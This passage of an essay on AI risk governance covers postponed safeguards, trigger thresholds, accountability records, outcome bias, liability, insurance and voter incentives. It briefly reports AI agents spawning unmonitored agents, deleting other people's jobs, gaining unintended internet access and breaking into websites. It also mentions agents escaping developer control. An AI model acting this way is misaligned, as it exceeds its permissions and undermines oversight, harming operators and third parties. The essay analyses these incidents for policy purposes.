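Blocking immediately would cost $23 million more than the chosen option and remove a further 30% of the risk. That extra protection is worth $3 million on the best estimate, so it would cost nearly eight times its value. On the dissenter's estimate it is worth $15 million, so it would cost only about one and a half times its value.

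On either estimate, an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits favours waiting. The British rule might not, because costs one and a half times the benefits are hardly in gross disproportion to them. If Fenwick uses a factor of 3, it should block at once when the chance is above about 1 in 390, which is why it set the third trigger at 1 in 400. The dissenter already thinks the chance is higher than that. The postponement therefore depends on the chief executive's reasons for preferring the best estimate, and he should add them to the record. If he is wrong, he may find out from the outside test three weeks later.

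The figures would be much less certain in a real company. Writing them down still helps, because a director who thinks $10 billion is too low, or that the limits won't remove half the risk, can change that number and see whether the decision would change.

### Triggers and expiry dates

The last entry in Fenwick's record is an expiry date for the delay. Normally a postponed safeguard stays postponed until somebody acts. With an expiry date, it takes effect unless somebody renews the delay, so the people who want more time have to make the case for it.

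Airlines already postpone repairs in this way. An approved list lets an aircraft fly with certain equipment out of order, but only for a limited time, often 3, 10 or 120 days depending on the item. After that, the aircraft can't fly until mechanics fix the equipment, unless the airline has permission for an extension.

Anthropic's August report described a safeguard that could have benefited from a deadline. An employee whose AI use the company didn't monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with access to very sensitive resources. The agent created more unmonitored agents and, apparently by accident, deleted other people's jobs. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic admitted that its monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees" and said it was trying to improve. Anthropic didn't set a deadline in that passage or specify which sensitive work should stop if the gap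 remains.

A trigger for acting works best when outsiders can track how close it is from one report to the next. For example, Anthropic tests whether its models can diagnose research problems that its staff have already solved. Its best internal model scored 62.8% in the August report, and the company thought that about 85% would indicate a model able to replace its researchers.

Anthropic's formal threshold for automated research is harder to apply because it depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress relative to the past, which nobody can rerun. The company revised the definition on 8 July, a week before the date to which the August report applies. It explained that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress held steady, even if it would have been far slower without AI. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk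 Report* (2026), the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it was plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold.

The revision may well have been an honest improvement to a difficult definition. But when a company can redefine a trigger as its models approach it, outsiders can't tell whether the company is improving the rule or avoiding it. A deadline change in 2024 raised the same doubt. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month limit, and it extended the limit to six months so that staff would not have to rush. Companies need to be able to correct bad rules, but they could have someone other than the decision's owner approve the change, and keep the old trigger in force for any model already close to it.

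### Do records improve decisions?

Experiments suggest that having to explain a decision helps only in some circumstances. In their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people thought more carefully and self-critically if they learned before making up their minds that they would have to justify themselves. This worked best when the audience was well informed, had a legitimate reason to ask, cared about accuracy and about how people reached their decisions, and had not revealed its own opinion.

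People tended to agree with their audience when they knew its views, and to look for reasons they had been right once they had committed themselves. A chief executive who decides first and then asks staff to write the justification may therefore become more attached to a bad decision than if no justification had been written.

Lerner and Tetlock also compared accountability for process, in which people answer for how they decided, with accountability for outcomes. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, business students put money into a product, learned that it had done badly and then decided how much more to spend on it. Those who expected others to judge how they decided put less money into the failing product than those who expected others to judge the result. The type of accountability could have a similar effect on a leader who has postponed a safeguard several times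 and would be embarrassed to stop postponing it.

Later evidence gives more support to accountability for outcomes. Welton Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Those held accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for their method, although the second group shared more useful knowledge with others. The forecasters had many questions with clear answers, but a leader who accepts a 1 in 1,000 risk will almost always see nothing happen, even if the true risk was 1 in 50. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of whether the decision was sound. Fenwick's record partly solves this by including predictions that can be checked within weeks, such as the false alarm rate.

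The timing of outside review matters too. Under its policy, Anthropic sends a report to outside reviewers within a week of sending it to the board, after the chief executive has approved it. METR's review of the August report was published almost 12 weeks after the report. Anthropic aims to complete reviews before the board sees the report, which would fit the experiments better. Reviewers also need access to material withheld from the public. For a pilot report in 2025, Anthropic let METR and an internal review team read all the redacted text and asked them whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025).

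A badly made record can be worse than none, because people trust it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

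BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified when it handed over its work, and did not make this clear to the ministry. The ministry's team then rated the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, failed to challenge the work properly. Haddon-Cave thought almost everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. He wanted future safety cases to be short and easy to understand, with the people who operate the aircraft closely involved. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that writers would look for danger.

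There are signs of the same problem in AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August runs to 186 pages and argues in part that the company's monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and broke into real websites in three incidents, before the company found out through a review it began after the events at OpenAI. Unlike the Nimrod team, Anthropic published many of its own failures, and the report has a section on how its argument about misalignment might be wrong.

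The experiments and the Nimrod case support using a short record, written before the decision and sent to a critic who has the time and authority to object. Neither is evidence that a longer report is safer.

### Records in court

Lawyers have some reason to advise companies not to put dangers in writing. Fenwick's record contains a price for a safeguard, a warning from the head of security testing and the company's decision to wait. It would be damaging evidence after a disaster, and mock jurors in Viscusi's experiments punished companies over less damaging evidence.

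But a company that keeps no record of its decision will still leave evidence of the warning. The head of security testing will remember it and has probably sent it by email. Without a record, a jury may see the warning but not the interim limits or the reasons for preferring another estimate. In Britain, an employer that has to prove a safeguard was not reasonably practicable will struggle if it never weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble the safeguard would have required. A Delaware court let the case against Blue Bell's directors proceed partly because their minutes showed no discussion of food safety.

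A record may protect Delaware directors too well, because it helps them show that they discussed a risk before choosing to take it. So outsiders have reason to examine the quality of the reasoning as well as check that a document exists.

If a company's lawyers think a record would show that a delay was indefensible, the company should install the safeguard. It is harder to decide what to do when the delay is reasonable but a jury might misunderstand it. Legislators could help by limiting how victims' lawyers may use certain documents. American law already keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. It also protects some of the safety analysis that hospitals share with specialist organisations, but not patients' ordinary medical records.

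A similar rule for AI could keep a developer's estimates and internal debate out of claims for damages, while still letting victims use the underlying test results and regulators see everything. The rule would deprive victims of some of their best evidence, so the developer should have to earn its protection. The protection might apply only if the developer gave the regulator the full record on the day of the decision, and end if the developer ignored a trigger or let the expiry date pass without installing the safeguard.

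## How should leaders answer for the risk they accepted?

A leader who signs a decision to wait has accepted a risk, but most of the harm would fall on other people. Unlike a mountaineer, who can accept the consequences of a climb because she is the one who would fall, a chief executive can't accept an AI catastrophe on behalf of strangers who never agreed to it, so he can only answer to them for his decision.

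Leaders can answer for the risk they accepted by explaining themselves, taking the blame, paying compensation or losing their jobs, and any of these can happen without the others. An insurer may pay for an accident that was nobody's fault. A minister may resign over a failure she knew nothing about, because the public no longer trusts her department. A board may dismiss a chief executive who keeps his fortune and never explains what he did.

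After an AI disaster that killed dozens of people or cost a few billion dollars, survivors could still demand explanations, assign blame, remove the people in charge and get compensation. After one that cost tens of trillions, they could do the first three if courts and elections still worked, but no company could pay for the damage. If everyone died, or AI systems took lasting control, nobody could hold a leader to account. Leaders can therefore answer for the worst outcomes only in advance, by explaining the risk to the people who would bear it while those people can still object, and by facing penalties for how they handle it before anything goes wrong.

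### Moral luck

Suppose two chief executives, Reed and Shaw, postpone installing the same monitor for their AI agents for four months, on the same evidence and for the same poor reason. Reed's agents cause no trouble, but Shaw's break into a hospital network, and 200 patients die. Most people would blame Shaw far more, although the two executives differ only in luck.

Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this problem famous as "moral luck" in a pair of 1976 papers. Nagel pointed out that we think people deserve blame only for what they control, yet we constantly judge them by results they don't control. A drunk driver whose car swerves onto the pavement is lucky if nobody is walking there, and we blame him much less than if he had killed someone. Nagel didn't think we could easily give up either habit of thought.

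The case for judging Reed and Shaw alike is that they made the same choice. If blame measures how badly someone chose, it can't depend on what happened afterwards. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman has suggested that someone like Shaw is responsible for the deaths, and so for more than someone like Reed, but is no more to blame. This seems right about blame. If so, Reed deserves as much criticism as Shaw, but will probably receive none.

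Outcomes may still matter in other ways. Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that no bystander feels, and we would think less of him if he got over it quickly. Shaw likewise owes the patients' families an explanation, an apology and compensation. Reed does not owe these because there are no such families in Reed's case.

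David Lewis offered a different defence of unequal treatment in "The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance" (1989). He asked why the law punishes murderers more than people who try to kill and fail. If two people take the same gamble with someone's life, and the law punishes severely only when the victim dies, both face the same chance of severe punishment. The law in effect makes them enter a lottery like the one they imposed on their victims. Lewis thought this might be just, though he wasn't sure. The argument is little help with a catastrophe that leaves nobody to carry out the punishment, because the lottery is fair only if the losers are punished.

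A disaster can also be evidence about how large the risk was. Suppose both companies put the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000, and an outside observer thinks there is a 10% chance that it was 1 in 50. After Shaw's disaster, the observer should raise that 10% to about 69%. If the observer had heard only about Reed's four quiet months, the figure would have fallen to 9.8%. But if the two companies ran the same risk, Shaw's disaster is equally strong evidence that Reed's estimate was too low. The disaster is therefore a reason to investigate how both companies arrived at 1 in 1,000, and it doesn't justify treating Reed more gently.

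### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

People judge decisions by their results even when the results are poor evidence of how good the decisions were, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias. In a 1988 experiment by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, 20 students rated a series of medical decisions that differed only in who made them and how they turned out. The students gave higher ratings to the decisions that turned out well.

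In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version of the story. A 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. Depending on the version, either he or his physician decided to go ahead, and the operation succeeded or failed.

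Participants rated the decision higher when the operation succeeded, by 0.77 standard deviations in one comparison and 1.10 in the other. The original study found smaller differences, between 0.21 and 0.53, perhaps because each student had seen both outcomes and remembered the earlier rating. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who read about a success would rate the decision higher than a random person who read about a failure roughly 71% to 78% of the time. Even participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count rated the decision 0.64 standard deviations higher after a success. Everyone had read that the risk was 8%, so the failure gave them little reason to think the risk had been higher.

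Hindsight bias is the related tendency to think, once something has happened, that it was likely all along. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by asking people to read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate the chances of four possible outcomes. People who had read that the British won gave that outcome a 57% chance on average, compared with about 34% among people who didn't know the result. In 2021, Jieying Chen and colleagues repeated another of Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, this time with 890 participants, and again found the bias.

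*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested whether hindsight affects judgements of negligence. In the study, 76 Stanford students listened to half an hour of testimony about a new drawbridge in Duluth. For $100,000 a year, the city could employ an operator through the winter to raise the bridge if ice or loose boats threatened to dam the river. Because a flood would do $1 million of damage, the instructions told the students that the precaution was worth taking if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

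Of the students who acted as members of a planning committee, deciding before anything had happened, only 24% (6 of 25) would have hired the operator. The others acted as jurors after a flood, and 57% of them (29 of 51) found the city liable for not having hired one. About half of these jurors heard the judge warn that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and tell them to imagine how events could have turned out differently. The warning made almost no difference, since 56% of those who heard it found the city liable, compared with 58% of those who didn't.

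The study was small, and the students reached their verdicts alone instead of deliberating as a jury. They also weren't told about the burden of proof, which may have made the gap larger than it would be in court. But Reid Hastie, David Schkade and John Payne found a similar effect in 1999 when adults eligible for jury service judged a railway accident. Neither experiment shows which group was right. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may instead underestimate dangers that haven't happened yet, in which case the planning committee made the mistake.

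Both errors are likely with AI. Before a disaster, a board may approve a risk too easily because it looks remote. Afterward, a jury may think the danger was obvious, and a warning from the judge is evidently not enough to correct that error. It would be better for independent people to judge the decision from its written record before anyone knows the outcome.

### Harm too large to pay for

When the possible harm far exceeds everything a company owns, the legal incentive to spend on safety is too weak, even if the victims are certain to win. Kamin and Rachlinski had the opposite worry, that hindsight bias would make companies spend too much on safety because they would expect to lose in court after any accident.

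Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of doing $100 trillion of harm. The expected loss to the world is $1 trillion. But the victims can't collect more than the company has, so its expected liability is at most 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth $500 billion to the public and no more than $5 billion to the company. Directors who cared only about the shareholders' money would refuse to pay $6 billion for the safeguard.

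Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it cannot pay for the harm it causes. Threatening its executives with prison would help somewhat, since nobody else can serve the sentence for them, but they can serve at most a lifetime, however many people they harm. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) points out that governments are also judgment-proof when the risk is extinction.

The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making AI developers pay for the risk of catastrophe before one happens. When an AI model causes a smaller harm that could have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked. Weil would also impose strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove negligence. American law already applies this rule to activities that stay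 dangerous even when people are careful, such as blasting with dynamite. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil wants courts to treat the development of the most advanced AI the same way.

Under his proposal, courts would use punitive damages to close the $990 billion gap between the trillion-dollar company's expected liability and the expected harm. If the conduct behind the 1% risk also causes, on average, ten small accidents that do $10 million of damage each, a court would have to award $99 billion in punitive damages for each accident. The company would then bear the full expected cost of the risk while it could still pay, and it would have a strong reason to buy the $6 billion safeguard.

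An award of $99 billion for $10 million of damage is a ratio of 9,900 to one. In 2003 the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages would satisfy the Constitution. It has allowed higher ratios when the wrongdoing could have caused much greater harm, and in 1993 it upheld an award 526 times the actual damages partly for that reason. Weil's larger awards would still far exceed anything the court has accepted, and Trout thinks they might violate due process.

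Courts would also have to guess the numbers used to set each award. If the same conduct would cause a hundred small accidents instead of ten, each award should be $9.9 billion. Trout expects such estimates to vary so much from case to case that a company might decide good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research. Most American injury claims end in dismissal or settlement, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes, so courts would rarely establish how close an accident had come to a catastrophe. This last problem is less serious, because a company that fears a huge award will pay more to settle.

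Weil acknowledges in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that companies might prevent the small accidents that attract punitive damages without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would therefore allow these damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the larger risk. They might apply to a break-in by agents that escaped their developer's control, since better control of agents would also help against worse attacks, but probably not to a chatbot's bad medical advice. However, if the first serious accident is the catastrophe, courts will have had no smaller case in which to award the damages.

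*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that liability should be the main way to govern advanced AI because it makes developers pay for the risks they impose on others. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mostly as a "gap-filler" until regulators have proper rules. Their view is more convincing for catastrophes, where liability depends on informative small accidents and on courts that can interpret them. Weil's case is strong for the many harms that a company can afford to pay for.

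### Insurance and near misses

Compulsory insurance would put a price on risk before anyone is hurt. In a talk that Harvard (2026) hosted in February, Weil proposed that developers carry more liability insurance as their models become more dangerous. Insurers have reason to inspect customers and charge careless ones more. But insurers have limited money too, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) takes it as obvious that no commercial insurer can cover extinction. Insurers also dislike vague risks. In the 1980s, vaccine makers and day-care centres were among those that struggled to find cover because of uncertainty about American liability law.

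Trout proposes that the government act as insurer. Developers of the largest models would pay a fee for each training run, based on experts' estimates of how much that run might harm the public. For a run with a 1% chance of doing $100 trillion of harm, the full fee would be $1 trillion, which would amount to a ban for a company worth that much. At a chance of 1 in 10,000, the fee would fall to $10 billion, so developers would have a strong incentive to prove that their models were safer. The government would spend some of the money on safety research. The fee is in effect a tax on risk, because nobody would receive a payout in the worst case.

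The experts would include the developers, who know the most and have the strongest reason to understate the danger. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own estimate when calculating its fee. He would also pay experts more for answers that are more common than the group predicted, a technique called the Bayesian Truth Serum that rewards honesty if most of the others are honest. It can't correct a mistake that the experts share. Forecasters also disagree widely about AI. A fee based on the specialists' estimates in the 2022 forecasting tournament would have been about six times as high as one based on the superforecasters' estimates. Even so, a rough price would improve on the scheme for American nuclear plants, whose operators paid fees based on the reactor's maximum power and couldn't lower them by running it more safely.

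Penalties for near misses can be set without estimating the eventual damage. They also treat Reed and Shaw alike, since both exposed the public to the same danger. British safety law already works this way. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum's trustees for letting the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease grow in a cooling system. The prosecution didn't have to prove that anyone had caught the disease, because exposing the public to the risk was itself the offence.

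The main objection is that companies will hide near misses if they expect a fine for them. American aviation regulators have partly addressed this problem by usually waiving the penalty for a pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it to a NASA database within ten days. An AI regulator could similarly be lenient when a developer promptly reports an unexpected failure, and punish concealment heavily. It shouldn't extend that leniency to a deliberate decision to run agents without a legally required safeguard.

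Near misses may also be hard to identify, because nobody knows how close a given incident came to catastrophe. A regulator can avoid this problem by penalising the missing safeguard, as police fine a speeding driver without working out whom he might have hit.

### What voters reward

Politicians rarely pay compensation, so the threat of losing office matters more to them. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) examined whether American voters use that threat to encourage prevention. They compared county results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters. Where relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes, although they estimated that each dollar saved about $15 in later damage.

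From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and only $195 million on preparedness. A president who thinks mainly about re-election has good reason to keep it that way, because he gets no credit for a flood that never happens but can win votes by sending money after one that does. Only relief paid directly to individuals won votes, which is discouraging for AI policy because an audit of an AI model doesn't give voters any money.

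Later studies disagree. Morvan and Paty (2024), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, studied French mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. A natural disaster hurt a mayor's chances, but voters didn't reward prevention plans, even though the plans reduced the damage to local budgets. Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez (2025), in *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, found that a Mexico City programme that helped households cope with water shortages did win votes for the party that ran it. Families could see that programme working in their own homes, which may explain the difference.

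Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) make the most direct challenge in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. They asked people what they wanted instead of inferring it from elections. Of 2,932 Americans surveyed in 2021, 69% would prioritise prevention over relief and 20% would do the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Voters also approved 82% of the 11 real referendums on disaster preparedness held since 1990, compared with about 75% of referendums in general, though 11 is a small sample.

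Survey answers have no consequences for the people who give them, and an imaginary governor's record is much easier to see than a real one's. But the two American studies are compatible if voters want prevention and seldom hear about it. Gilens and colleagues favour this explanation. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, which surveyed both state legislators and the public, also blames politicians for failing to use the support that exists. If this explanation is right, a minister could make an AI safety bill less politically damaging by publicising what it prevents.

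Some AI executives seem to expect politicians to wait for a disaster. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) relays an October Axios report that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for a political revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. They reportedly thought no regulation could pass beforehand and wanted to influence the rules that would follow. OpenAI said its exercises covered a range of scenarios and treated none as inevitable, while Anthropic declined to comment. Preparing rules for a crisis is sensible, but rules adopted afterward would come too late to protect the victims of the first attack.

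### When the danger never comes

A leader can also lose office for taking a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary. Fishman and Klunover (2020), in *To Act or not to Act?*, modelled a politician who knows the chance of a disaster better than the voters do. They remove her from office if she does nothing and the disaster strikes, or if she pays to prevent it and they then learn there was no danger.

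If the truth always comes out, the leader in the model is most likely to stay in office if she acts only when the disaster is more likely than not. She will therefore ignore a warning that the chance of disaster has risen from its usual 5% to 40%. If the truth comes out half the time after she acts, she is most likely to stay in office if she acts whenever the chance is above one in three. Voters would be better off if she acted whenever the chance was higher than usual.

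Fishman and Klunover also considered voters who try to judge a politician's competence from her choice. These voters do worse than those who judge by results. A politician who knows only the average risk always makes the same choice, so a well-informed politician who makes that choice risks looking ignorant. In the end, both kinds of politician do the same thing whatever the evidence. But voters in the model never see what the politician knew. If she published her evidence before the outcome, they could judge the decision itself.

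People who forgive a leader for a reasonable delay that ended badly should also forgive one for a reasonable precaution that proved unnecessary. In the earlier example, a measure that costs 10 is well worth taking against a danger that has a 10% chance of being real. If ten leaders each take it against a separate danger of this kind, they will spend 100 in total and prevent a loss of 800 on average. Typically, nine of them will have spent the money on a danger that wasn't real. If voters punish those nine, the leader facing a real danger will have little reason to act either.

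People often can't tell whether a precaution was wasted. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars before 2000 to stop computers misreading the new date. Very little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the repairs worked or the danger had been exaggerated. Likewise, if an AI company postponed a model for six weeks and nothing happened, critics could call the delay pointless, and the company couldn't show what would have happened without it.

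A cautious leader still has to answer for her decision, because precautions can hurt people too. She should be able to say how likely she thought the danger was, why a less burdensome measure wouldn't have been enough and what evidence would have changed her mind. The American officials who ordered the swine flu vaccine never put a number on the chance of a pandemic, and they didn't decide in advance what would make them change course. If a precaution was reasonable but its burden fell heavily on a few people, the government that ordered it should compensate them, since they bore that burden for everyone else's protection.
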